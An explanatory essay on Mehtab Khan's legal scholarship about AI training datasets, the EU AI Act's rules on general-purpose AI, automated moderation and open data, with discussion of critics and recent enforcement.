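# Mehtab Khan on AI training data and the regulation of general-purpose AI

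## Khan's career and the dataset accountability framework

Mehtab Khan is a legal scholar who works on copyright, online platforms and artificial intelligence. She studied law in Lahore and at the University of California, Berkeley, where she completed a doctorate in 2021 on "The Role of Intermediaries in Shaping Fair Use". Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. The intermediaries are platforms such as Google and Wikipedia, which have to work through complicated copyright rules to make knowledge available. Internet users' difficulty in accessing knowledge partly inspired the research, according to Cleveland State University College of Law's profile *Mehtab Khan*.

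Khan's CV lists work in 2015 at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 2018 she advised Creative Commons, which writes standard licences that authors use to let others reuse their work, on whether those licences suit Indigenous knowledge. She was a resident fellow at Yale's Information Society Project from 2021 to 2023, then spent a year at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center studying ways to govern AI development and deployment. She has been an assistant professor at Cleveland State since August 2024.

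Much of Khan's writing on AI starts with data. A training dataset is the collection of text, images or other material from which an AI model learns. Large datasets are usually built by web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. According to Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, made up 60 per cent of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers use another kind of dataset, called a benchmark, to measure how well a model handles material it has not seen before, as the Open Data Institute's *A data for AI taxonomy* explains.

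### Subjects and stages

In the summer of 2021, as a visiting researcher at Stanford, Khan prepared expert comments for Senator Ron Wyden's office on the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act. A 2019 version of the bill would have required companies to evaluate how their systems' training data affected accuracy, bias, privacy and security. The bill is part of a wider group of proposals for algorithmic accountability, which would make the developers and users of automated systems explain and answer for them. By October 2021 Khan was giving talks on "dataset accountability", which applies the same demand to people who build and share datasets. A year later she and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, posted a 79-page paper on the subject, which the *Ohio State Technology Law Journal* accepted for its 2023 volume.

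*The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* (Khan and Hanna, 2022) starts from a gap in legal scholarship. Computer scientists and social scientists had already written critically about datasets. Hanna had helped to survey that work in *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), which covered studies of how common ways of collecting and using data harm people and make systems perform badly. Lawyers had paid less attention, and how people make datasets was mostly discussed as part of broader arguments about bias and discrimination. This matters because bias is mainly a complaint about finished systems. Someone whose photograph or novel went into a dataset without permission may have a complaint much earlier, and it remains even if the system turns out to be perfectly fair.

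The paper covers large-scale language and computer vision datasets. Facial recognition had made the vision datasets controversial, and models that write human-like text were doing the same for the language datasets. Building either involves dozens of decisions about what to collect, how to label it, what to train on and how to make the result available to other researchers. Khan and Hanna divide this work into stages and identify the subjects, the people whom each stage can harm. A matrix of stages and subjects shows who is exposed at each stage. In their account, legal issues arise when someone collects the data, after developers have used it to build and evaluate models and applications, and when it spreads more widely.

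Collecting data raises several legal questions at once. Scraping involves copying, which copyright law covers. The copy may contain personal data, which would bring it under privacy law, and the website's terms of use may forbid scraping. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from billions of scraped faces, came into conflict with privacy authorities in the US, Europe and Australia.

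Permission to collect data does not settle questions about its later use. Mahari and Longpre's *Discit ergo est* treats scraping, training and output as separate points at which copyright infringement can occur. At the second of Khan and Hanna's points, the questions also include whether the data produced a discriminatory model and who is liable when the model causes an accident.

As a dataset is distributed, more parties hold copies of it. Dataset builders repackage each other's collections, and notes about ownership and licensing can be lost in the process, as Matulionyte describes. A laboratory that downloads a later version may not know what terms applied to the original.

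An earlier paper, *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), examined 14 datasets of people, 11 of which their owners had already taken down. Its grid set four components of dataset development (creation, composition, distribution and purpose) against nine types of ethical issue, such as privacy, offence and property rights. Khan and Hanna's grid lists people instead of types of issue, which is more useful to a lawyer because legal claims belong to people.

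Hanna's own earlier work offers an even closer comparison. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, by Hutchinson, Smart, Hanna and colleagues (2020), borrows a development cycle from software engineering in which the team documents its work at five stages: requirements analysis, design, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. These records are meant to show the deliberation behind a dataset that others will use and share. They directly help an engineer who inherits the dataset, but a person whose face is in it has no right to see them, and the cycle doesn't settle whether she could have refused to be included. Khan and Hanna's legal analysis also considers her and other outsiders who may have claims.

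### A portrait photograph in the matrix

Suppose a photographer posts a portrait of a friend online under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the picture with credit. A company scrapes it for an image dataset, trains a facial recognition system on the dataset, and then publishes the dataset for others to download. This example and its simplified groups of people do not come from Khan and Hanna's paper.

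| | Photographer | Person in the portrait | People the system later judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copyright, if the copying breaks the licence and no exception covers it | Data protection law, if the company had neither her consent nor another legal ground | No claim yet |
| Use in building a model | Copyright, for the copies that training requires | A request for erasure, where the law gives her one | Discrimination or liability law, if poor data leads to harmful errors |
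| Distribution | Copyright, for each further copy; in many countries also a right to credit | Data protection law again, now against every new holder | The same claims against whoever builds the next system |

The photographer who grants the licence can give away only their own rights. In *Creating and Evaluating datasets in AI*, Garasto warns dataset builders that a permissive licence may not mean the people in the data have consented. *Building Legal Datasets* (2021) advises builders to be deliberate about consent even when it is unclear whether the data counts as personal, and adds that people who have consented may withdraw at any time. EU, Chinese and Californian law all give people some right to have their data corrected or erased.

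The photographer agreed to reuse but may still have a complaint, because the licence requires credit and scraped datasets tend to lose it. A Common Crawl record contains a web address, the time of the scrape and the raw document, but is unlikely to identify an author, a title or a licence. How much the missing credit matters in court depends on the country. EU law permits copying for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. The British exception covers only non-commercial use. In the US, the company would argue fair use.

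Everyone in the table will find it harder to prove their case as time passes. According to research by Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni and Pinar Oruç, which Matulionyte quotes, legal departments tell commercial developers to "mine everything and then destroy the training material". Once the material is destroyed, examining the finished model will generally not reveal what went into it. People whom the system misjudges have the same problem, even though their own pictures were never in the dataset. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a dataset with too few images of people crossing streets would be strong evidence against the car's maker, but only if the dataset still exists.

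Not all the subjects of a dataset want more transparency, also. The photographer would like the company to publish the dataset so as to search it, while the sitter would like her face out of it. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026), which also examines risks to people stage by stage, lists this conflict as one between "public accountability" and "the right to be forgotten". Its entry on publishing data includes vigilante harassment and searchable stigma among the risks. The curators of ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, found one compromise by blurring all the human faces, citing privacy.

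### Reception

Hanna presented the paper in March 2023 in a public Silicon Flatirons lecture, *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, at the University of Colorado's law school. Readers have downloaded it more than 3,700 times from SSRN, a repository for working papers. Some academic work makes only slight use of the paper. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), for example, cites it for the term "dataset development" but does not apply the matrix.

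The most substantial response came from Jennifer King, the privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where Khan had spent the summer of 2021. In June 2023, King responded on her own behalf to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. She wrote that before considering the agency's questions about data, its staff "should first be aware of the excellent work" of Khan and Hanna (Stanford HAI, 2023). She valued the paper as an overview of the emerging mechanisms and as a way to assess whom each step of dataset creation can harm. She thought debate about AI harms had concentrated on outputs and neglected inputs.

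King's reservation was more about the mechanisms than the matrix. Most of the mechanisms Khan and Hanna discuss came from employees and researchers at large technology companies, who had the best access to data. King did not think this made the mechanisms invalid, but academics and civil society groups had had little chance to try them. She wanted public investment, open collaborations and regulatory pilots to find out whether they worked.

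The documentation literature supports her point. The engineering framework's eight authors all had Google addresses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a standard set of questions for dataset creators to answer and describes a trial with product teams at two major US technology companies. Its authors took comments from dozens of outside researchers, practitioners and policymakers, and had lawyers review the questions. But comments on a questionnaire do not show whether the answers help anyone harmed by a dataset.

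This has not obviously changed much since 2023. One newer documentation standard comes from an alliance of nineteen corporations, including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST began writing preliminary AI standards with public input. One draft contains a default profile for datasets, but the drafts then go to a process led by the private sector, which produces voluntary standards. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), a review of the tools now available, says that little is known about the motivations behind them.

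King also doubted how much individual rights can protect people. California lets people request the deletion of their data, but they may face hundreds or thousands of collectors and must make each request themselves. The person in the portrait, for example, would have to find every company that holds her picture.

A newer difficulty, according to Solow-Niederman's *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026), is that the boundaries between privacy law and copyright law, which formally have different requirements, are blurring where AI data is concerned, and that companies exploit the confusion. One of their tactics is to "buy" data from other businesses. For example, a platform might license its users' pictures to an AI developer under its terms of service. That deal could settle the copyright question without anyone raising the privacy of the people in the pictures. Unlike a checklist of copyright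 issues, the matrix at least accounts for those people, but it cannot provide the remedy they lack.

### Objections to data transparency

Almost every claim in the matrix depends on knowing what a dataset contains. In *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), Khan, Hanna and seven co-authors recommended regulation that forces organisations to disclose their training data. Matulionyte provides the fullest recent examination of whether disclosure works, concentrating on copyright holders and considering whether each proposal would help them, what it would cost, and how it would affect trade secrets and privacy.

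Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman reject the demand. They told the US Copyright Office that training on protected works is fair use, so rights holders have no legitimate interest in learning whose works a developer used. (Samuelson sat on Khan's doctoral committee.) Matulionyte replies that the law is unsettled and that training is likely to infringe in at least some cases and countries. Under Khan and Hanna's framework, the fair use argument, even if correct, applies only to copyright holders. People whose portraits are in a dataset have a privacy interest that fair use does not affect, and people harmed by a skewed dataset have an interest of their own.

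Developers more often claim trade secrecy. Christina Han, in a passage that Matulionyte quotes, calls training data "the secret recipe of their AI" and fears that forced disclosure would remove the incentive to build it. This argument is serious for a carefully curated private dataset, but much weaker when a developer would only have to reveal that it used a public dataset, which its competitors can also download. US law protects information as a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it independent economic value, and Matulionyte doubts that avoiding lawsuits or bad press qualifies. Stability AI named the public dataset behind its first Stable Diffusion image generators, then said less with each version as lawsuits against AI developers accumulated. The timing looks suspicious, though it doesn't prove motive, and it is hard to see what commercial advantage the later silence protected.

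Privacy is a better objection, at least to publishing whole datasets. Publication would expose medical details, names and faces to everyone in order to inform a few rights holders. Those rights holders might not learn much, because searching a large dataset takes technical skill that individual authors seldom have, and an author who finds her work may still be unable to tell whether it came from a licensed source.

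Establishing who owns each item in a dataset, and on what terms, costs much more than putting the files online. One project that tried to add this information to popular text datasets needed so much human labour that the method is hard to scale. Developers who use federated learning never hold the training data, which stays with third parties while the model trains on it. The developers receive only the result.

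Two weaker forms of disclosure avoid some of these problems. The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Summaries reveal few secrets and little personal information, but they may be too vague to use. A novelist who reads that a dataset contains 11,000 books from a certain website still does not know whether hers is one of them. Somebody also has to check that the summary is accurate.

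Han instead proposes certification, in which a body bound by confidentiality inspects the data and confirms that the developer has cleared the rights. This could work for a small dataset from licensed sources. It is harder with billions of items, because some authors are unknown, some rights have changed hands, and national laws differ on what needs clearing. Rights holders also might not trust the certificate, since only courts can settle many of these questions. Matulionyte concludes that none of the three measures suits every dataset and proposes a more flexible scheme.

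Cost seems the hardest of these objections to answer, and much of it comes from documenting data late. Matulionyte expects summaries to be cheap provided the developer has documented the data properly from the start of the project. Binding duties to do so are only now emerging. This is a practical reason to treat collection as a separate stage, as Khan and Hanna do. A scraper can save the licence notice on a photographer's page along with the photograph at almost no cost. Five years later, after the dataset has been repackaged several times, the page may be gone, and no certifier or court could then cheaply find out what the photographer had agreed to.

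## Regulating how AI is built: the EU AI Act brief and online speech tools

Khan and Hanna traced harms to decisions people make while building a dataset. In 2023, Khan and seven co-authors made a similar argument to EU lawmakers about whole models, and in 2024 she applied it to software that helps govern online speech.

### Intended purpose in the draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (the Act's word for a developer) had in mind. A system for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, so its provider had to meet safety and documentation requirements. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), a conference draft, traces the idea to product safety law. The idea suits a product with one main use, such as a toaster, but a model that can write poems,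 summarise contracts and rank CVs has no comparable purpose. OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-3, ten months before the proposal, but the Commission kept to the approach of a February 2020 white paper.

General-purpose AI therefore fell largely outside the draft. A developer who named no particular use did not have to document the system as high-risk. But a small company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have been responsible for a model whose training data it had never seen.

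In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted a different text. According to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, this text applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but a later implementing act would specify how they applied, following a consultation and an impact assessment.

The Council's text exempted from these duties any developer that had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions of use" or in other accompanying information, unless the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". That condition has some force, since a company with millions of customers almost certainly knows that some of them use its system to sort job applications. But regulators would have had to argue about what the developer expected before they could examine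 its conduct.

### The April 2023 brief

*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023) criticized the Council's exception, among other things. Its eight authors were Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, Khan, and the independent researcher Zeerak Talat. The AI Now Institute's announcement omits Solaiman and counts "over 50" other signatories, while the Mozilla Foundation's includes Solaiman and counts 57. The document itself lists nine institutions and 63 people, including the authors and Jennifer King, who later recommended Khan and Hanna's paper to a US agency.

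The brief called for a broad definition of general-purpose AI and described the Council's as a good model, which covered translation, pattern detection and image and speech recognition as well as systems that generate content. Myers West told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that work on the brief had begun before ChatGPT came out. A law only about chatbots would miss the facial recognition services that cloud companies already sold, as well as statistical models that a hospital could adapt to predict health risks or a public agency to allocate benefits.

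The authors think some harms are present in a model before anyone chooses a use for it. Models had produced hate speech and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. The brief states that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI [general-purpose AI] model itself". This is too strong, because a company that builds a chatbot on the model can filter phone numbers out of the chatbot's answers. But the company usually cannot remove them from the model, and it may not know what else to look for. The authors add that nobody can foresee every use of a versatile model and rate the risk of each.

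They therefore wanted duties throughout the product cycle, from collecting and labelling data to testing the finished model. Unlike most downstream companies, developers can inspect the training data, and many are large enough to afford evaluations. If the law covers only finished applications, a developer does best by selling an unbranded model and leaving the legal risk to the buyer.

Khan gave Hendrix the example of a model that lets anyone imitate musicians without paying them. A regulator would "go back and look at how the company's collecting data", including its sources and the licensing terms it followed. This is a good example because copyright generally does not protect a style, so the imitation might not be infringement even if the developer had copied the recordings unlawfully.

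A disclaimer like the Council's would have undone much of this. The brief compares it to privacy notices, which usually fail to inform the people they are addressed to. The disclaimer, which could be a single sentence in the instructions, would remove the developer's incentive to check its own work and make smaller companies liable for choices they had not made. The brief accepts that those companies should be responsible for the specific setting in which they use a model.

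The brief also warned that a law endorsing particular tests could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise". Facial recognition can score well on a benchmark overall and much worse for racial and gender minorities, and text generation had few agreed tests at all. The brief described standard documentation as one step in a wider evaluation, and said civil society groups and independent researchers should help choose the methods. This is sensible, but a regulator needs something definite to enforce. If the methods remain undecided for too long, developers will in practice choose their own.

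### The case for regulating only high-risk uses

Trade associations wanted the Act to keep its focus on how AI is used. In September 2022 the software industry group BSA (2022) led ten associations in urging the EU to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wrote that regulating it broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from useful systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) warned that putting high-risk requirements on every general-purpose system could deprive Europeans of low-risk ones. A year after BSA's statement, about fifteen associations made a request similar to the disclaimer discussed earlier. They asked negotiators to let developers prohibit high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

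The Chamber's objection has some merit. Most uses of a language model are harmless, and a developer cannot properly assess the risks of using its model for recruitment if it doesn't know whether anyone will. The objection is strongest against treating all general-purpose models as high-risk, which Kak called for in the Mozilla Foundation's announcement. The brief itself asks for due diligence, documentation and evaluation before release. Its response to the industry is that rules on use alone leave the work to companies that lack the information to do it. The fact that most uses are harmless doesn't answer that argument, because a company that builds a recruitment tool still needs to know what went into the model.

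However, the brief does not explain how duties should vary with a model's size or reach, and this became a main issue in the negotiations. Google opposed a multi-tier system in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) because it thought the concepts were unclear and the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk.

### The Act as adopted

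Lawmakers adopted the Act in June 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Its duties have applied since August 2025, whatever use the developer has in mind. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text, under which every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) to request;
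- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, subject to protection for trade secrets;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

Openly released models can be exempt from the first two duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Google had objected to such thresholds.

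Much of this resembles what the brief recommended, but that is poor evidence that the brief influenced it. The Council had proposed duties for developers four months before the brief came out. Boine and Rolnick attribute lawmakers' change of approach to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though BSA was already opposing such proposals two months earlier.

The Act defines general-purpose AI more narrowly than the authors wanted. A model must have "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines used a rough test of 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A facial recognition service or a hospital's statistical model would normally fail that test, so the Act regulates such tools mainly according to how they are used.

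Facial recognition is an exception. The brief's example of harm in development was an image dataset built by mass scraping without consent and then used for a facial recognition tool. Since February 2025 the Act has banned untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The ban applies directly to data collection, and a good later use of the database does not excuse a breach.

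For other training data, the Act mostly requires developers to describe what they did. Article 53 does not itself require a developer to remove medical records from a dataset or test a model for hate speech, although data protection law may require removing the records. In July 2025, the Commission approved a template for the public summary, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Larger developers must list only the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, so a photographer with a small website will probably not find it listed.

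Article 53 has no exception for developers who rule out high-risk uses, so on this point the Act matches the brief. Article 25 of the 2024 text still allows a narrower disclaimer. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider, and the original provider must help with information and technical access. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that the system should not be made high-risk. The downstream company can still get the basic documentation of the underlying model, but it may get no help with the system built on that model.

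The Act also avoids writing particular tests into law. Developers can rely on a code of practice until European standards exist, or show compliance in some other adequate way. The Act is weaker on checking the results. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

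### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand information, examine models and order corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says it still prefers to start by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

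The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, whose position was the brief's main concern. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

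Staffing may limit how far these inquiries go. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The duties for general-purpose AI remain in place. For at least sixteen months, the EU can therefore fine the developer of a general-purpose model for poor documentation while the maker of a recruitment tool has no high-risk duties to meet. The trade associations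 had asked for nearly the opposite. Because of the delay, it is also not yet clear whether other companies can use the developers' documentation to comply with the law, which is its main practical test.

The amendments treat intended purpose inconsistently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still lets the provider determine a system's purpose when defining safety components. But a new ban, effective this December, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It applies both to systems intended for this and to systems where such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. For this harm at least, the provider's stated purpose does not settle whether the ban applies. The possible safeguards include data cleaning as well as output filters, so lawmakers did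 not assume that the remedy must lie in the model alone.

### Moderation and text generation

In *Framing Online Speech Governance as an Algorithmic Accountability Issue* (Khan, 2024), published in the *Indiana Law Journal Supplement*, Khan examines the automated tools that platforms use to moderate users' posts. These tools make errors on a large scale. She criticises law and policy for evaluating the errors case by case and neglecting how companies develop the tools.

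Suppose a company trains a hate speech detector on posts labelled by its staff, who marked a slur as abusive even when members of the targeted group used it about themselves. (The example is not Khan's.) The detector will remove thousands of harmless posts. Users can appeal and moderators can restore every post, but the detector will keep making the same mistake because it was trained on those labels.

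Khan considers such tools, which remove speech, together with text generators like ChatGPT, which produce it. Both commonly learn from large collections of text and from people's judgments about what is acceptable, and both produce too many results for anyone to check by hand. Chatbot developers also use detectors to block unwanted answers, and platforms can use language models to moderate posts. Because of the mislabelled slur, a platform could remove one person's post and a chatbot could refuse another person's question.

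Khan proposes algorithmic accountability as the common approach. Evaluating a detector in ways like those in the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act bill would mean recording who labelled the posts and what instructions they were given, then comparing error rates across dialects and groups. A text generator would also need other tests, such as measuring how often it makes false statements about real people.

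Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, had already criticized the post-by-post view in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022). Douek describes moderation as "mass speech administration" and argues that giving users ever more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre". Khan agrees with Douek about the problem but focuses on tools, whereas Douek focuses on the platform as an institution, including its design choices and the trade-offs it makes before anyone reviews a post. Khan's focus lets her include generators that belong to no platform, but it could miss some of what Douek describes. For example, a carefully built detector will still do damage if a platform sets it to delete anything with a one-in-five chance of being abusive, and inspecting the training data would not reveal that setting.

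Kate Klonick's reply to Douek, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023), defends individual procedures. Klonick argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, and that treating individual and systemic approaches as alternatives could undo protections that users have only recently won. The argument also applies to Khan's proposal, since appeals are one of the better ways to discover that a detector misreads a slur. An auditor could usefully start with the posts that moderators restored.

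### Free speech and liability in the United States

American law limits how far a government could act on either approach. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, so a law that told a platform which posts its detector must leave up would probably fail. Douek herself had warned in *Verified Accountability* that extensive government intervention can be a poor way to hold platforms accountable for their decisions about speech.

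Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a legal challenge, but they can still fail. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court sided with the platform X in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California requirement that platforms report how they define categories such as hate speech. A duty to report error rates or sources of training data would have a better chance in court because it would require facts about a product rather than a position on a disputed subject.

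Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* may help Khan's approach. Barrett wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it hands moderation to an AI tool and tells it to remove hateful content. If not, the Constitution might protect automated moderation less than human moderation. Platforms would also find it awkward to argue both that nobody can explain a detector's decisions and that every decision expresses the company's views.

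Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects good-faith removals. A platform is therefore seldom liable for its detector's mistakes, whether the detector removes too much or too little. The law is harder to apply to generated text, because a company whose model composes an answer has arguably helped to create it. A platform that only hosts another company's model falls between these two cases.

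Khan has drafted a proposal for a safe harbour, a conditional shield from liability, for platforms that host generative AI. US copyright law has had one since 1998 for services that host users' uploads, on conditions that include removing infringing material after a complaint. If a safe harbour for generative AI only required platforms to remove bad outputs after a complaint, it would repeat the case-by-case approach that Khan criticises in moderation. Protecting platforms only if all the models they host have documented training data would give developers a reason to keep records from the start.

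## Open data and openly released models

Much of the material in training datasets is open data, which anyone may download and reuse, either under an open licence or because it has no terms attached. Khan wrote about the drawbacks of open data in *Contextualizing ‘Open Data’ and AI*, which the AI Now Institute published in 2021, a year before she and Hanna posted their framework. The essay is the entry on "open" in the institute's AI Lexicon, a series of essays on AI vocabulary.

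### The 2021 essay "Open"

Khan credits open data with helping scientists respond to COVID-19, and she values open-source code because it lets people build technology together. But she complains that discussions of open data seldom cover how people collect it and pass it on.

Curators build open datasets by scraping "publicly available information" from social media and sites such as Wikipedia. Policymakers and curators in different countries disagree about what this phrase covers. The EU has a general data protection law, Illinois protects biometric data such as face scans, and some countries have almost no data protection law. Scrapers collect pictures from all of these places, so only some of the people pictured can object.

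Khan's main example of what happens after data is released is ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures from the web. Its makers meant it for object recognition, such as telling a cat from a dog, but developers have also used it to train systems for surveillance and for identifying military targets. In 2019, an app based on ImageNet returned racist, homophobic and sexist labels to people who uploaded selfies. Faces also got labels like "wrongdoer", which Khan connects to uses in criminal justice.

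The terms of use did little to discourage this. Anyone could download ImageNet subject to a short notice that Khan calls "somewhat vague", and some comparable datasets had no terms at all. ImageNet was also a benchmark, so laboratories wanted easy access to it to compare results. Khan thinks this spread its flaws further. That is probably less true of the offensive labels, because most of them were in the full collection, and the smaller set that laboratories normally use for comparisons has very few categories of people. Her point about terms is stronger. She wanted the law to clarify the obligations of curators and of the websites that host their datasets.

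The lack of recourse is worst for people outside rich countries. Clearview AI sold its facial recognition tools to state agencies in the United Arab Emirates, where the law discriminates against LGBTQ people. Someone there could be both in Clearview's database of scraped faces and a target of the agencies searching it. Clearview's American opponents were then arguing with the company about the First Amendment, and Khan could not see how winning would help anyone abroad.

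Five years later, the consolidated federal case is still open. The parties had agreed to give class members a stake of roughly 23 per cent in Clearview, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026). Public Citizen, an advocacy group acting for two objectors, argued that this effectively made people endorse the activity they had sued over. A federal appeals court threw out the approval of the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the nationwide class (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, 2026). The court had no substantive objection to paying people in shares or to a deal that did not restrict Clearview's conduct. A separate California case is expected to go to a jury in March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data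 privacy lawsuits*. Even a generous new settlement for a nationwide class would not help the person in the Emirates.

Khan thinks accountability starts with curators explaining why they chose certain categories and whom those categories serve, for instance by filling in datasheets. But she doubts that disclosure is enough, because "openness is as egalitarian as the infrastructures it operates on". News about how developers use ImageNet might lead to a lawsuit or an outside audit in the US, but to nothing in a country without the necessary courts and auditors. Khan raises this problem but doesn't solve it. Hosts could partly address it without new laws by accepting removal requests from people anywhere in the world, though this would not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

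### Indigenous knowledge and open licences

Khan's doubts about openness go back to her summer at Creative Commons. In its *Traditional Knowledge and the Commons* (2018), she objected to the common assumption that Indigenous communities' traditional knowledge is in the public domain. She traced this assumption to the doctrine of discovery, under which colonisers regarded Indigenous peoples as unable to own property and so treated their land and knowledge as free to take.

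Copyright law makes the mistake easy to repeat. It relies on an identifiable author, while a community may have developed a song or design over generations. It often requires a work to exist in fixed form, while many traditions are oral. Khan gives the example of a dance that varies from one performance to the next. A Western production could take one sequence from it. The community would have no copyright claim, and the sequence would lose its spiritual meaning.

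Open licences can make this worse, because the copyright holder who grants the licence may be a photographer or a museum rather than the community. Khan raises the same concern about datasets in the 2021 essay, since they may include knowledge from communities that have no say in how others collect or use it.

In 2018 she pointed to two projects, Mukurtu and Local Contexts, that let communities set their own terms. Local Contexts provides Traditional Knowledge Labels, under which use of the material depends on "cultural consent" (Creative Commons, 2019). The labels show respectful visitors to an archive what the community expects. They are much less useful against a scraper that discards them, and a community with no copyright may have no legal claim against a developer who ignores them.

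### Datasets as a public good

Khan's more recent draft, *Access to Datasets* (Khan, 2026), starts from the opposite problem, that too few people can get good data. She argues that access to AI datasets is a "core public good", comparable to open libraries and an open internet. She presented the draft at an online law and technology workshop in January 2026.

Khan writes that large-scale scraping favours companies that can afford to compile private datasets, and that the open datasets it has produced are sometimes of poor quality, untraceable and culturally narrow. Scraping also strains the sites that supply the material. Automated crawlers have increased the demands on Wikipedia, and Reddit and some digital archives have restricted scraping to protect themselves. A Harvard librarian interviewed in Harvard Law Today's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital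 diet* complains that commercial scrapers often overwhelm library systems.

Khan sees these defences as a retreat from open access. They mostly harm people other than the companies that caused the problem. When Reddit, Meta and X closed off data or began charging heavily for it, they shut out academics, civil society groups and small firms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why we need a Carnegie moment for the age of AI*. A large AI company can pay, and may already have copied the site.

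Economists call something a "public good" if people can use it without depleting it and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A dataset meets the first condition because copying it leaves as much for everyone else, whereas each crawler that scrapes a website takes up server capacity that readers need. This is a good practical argument for publishing a maintained dataset once instead of having hundreds of companies scrape the same archive, although developers who want the latest material will still send crawlers.

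Khan holds up Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative as a model. In the summer of 2025 it released a collection that she describes as over a million books in more than 250 languages. *AI Chatbots Need More Books to Learn From* (Price, 2025) quotes the Associated Press's figure of nearly one million books in 254 languages. Leppert, Cargnelutti and Brobston describe in *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* how the team removed duplicates, sorted the books by topic and cleaned up the scanned text.

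Harvard's collection contains about 242 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Meta had trained a recent model on more than 30 trillion, according to The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025), so the collection would have supplied less than 1 per cent. Books that are out of copyright also contain little recent science and a good deal of old prejudice. Libraries could provide better data than scraping does, in a wider range of languages, but they could not replace scraped data for the largest models.

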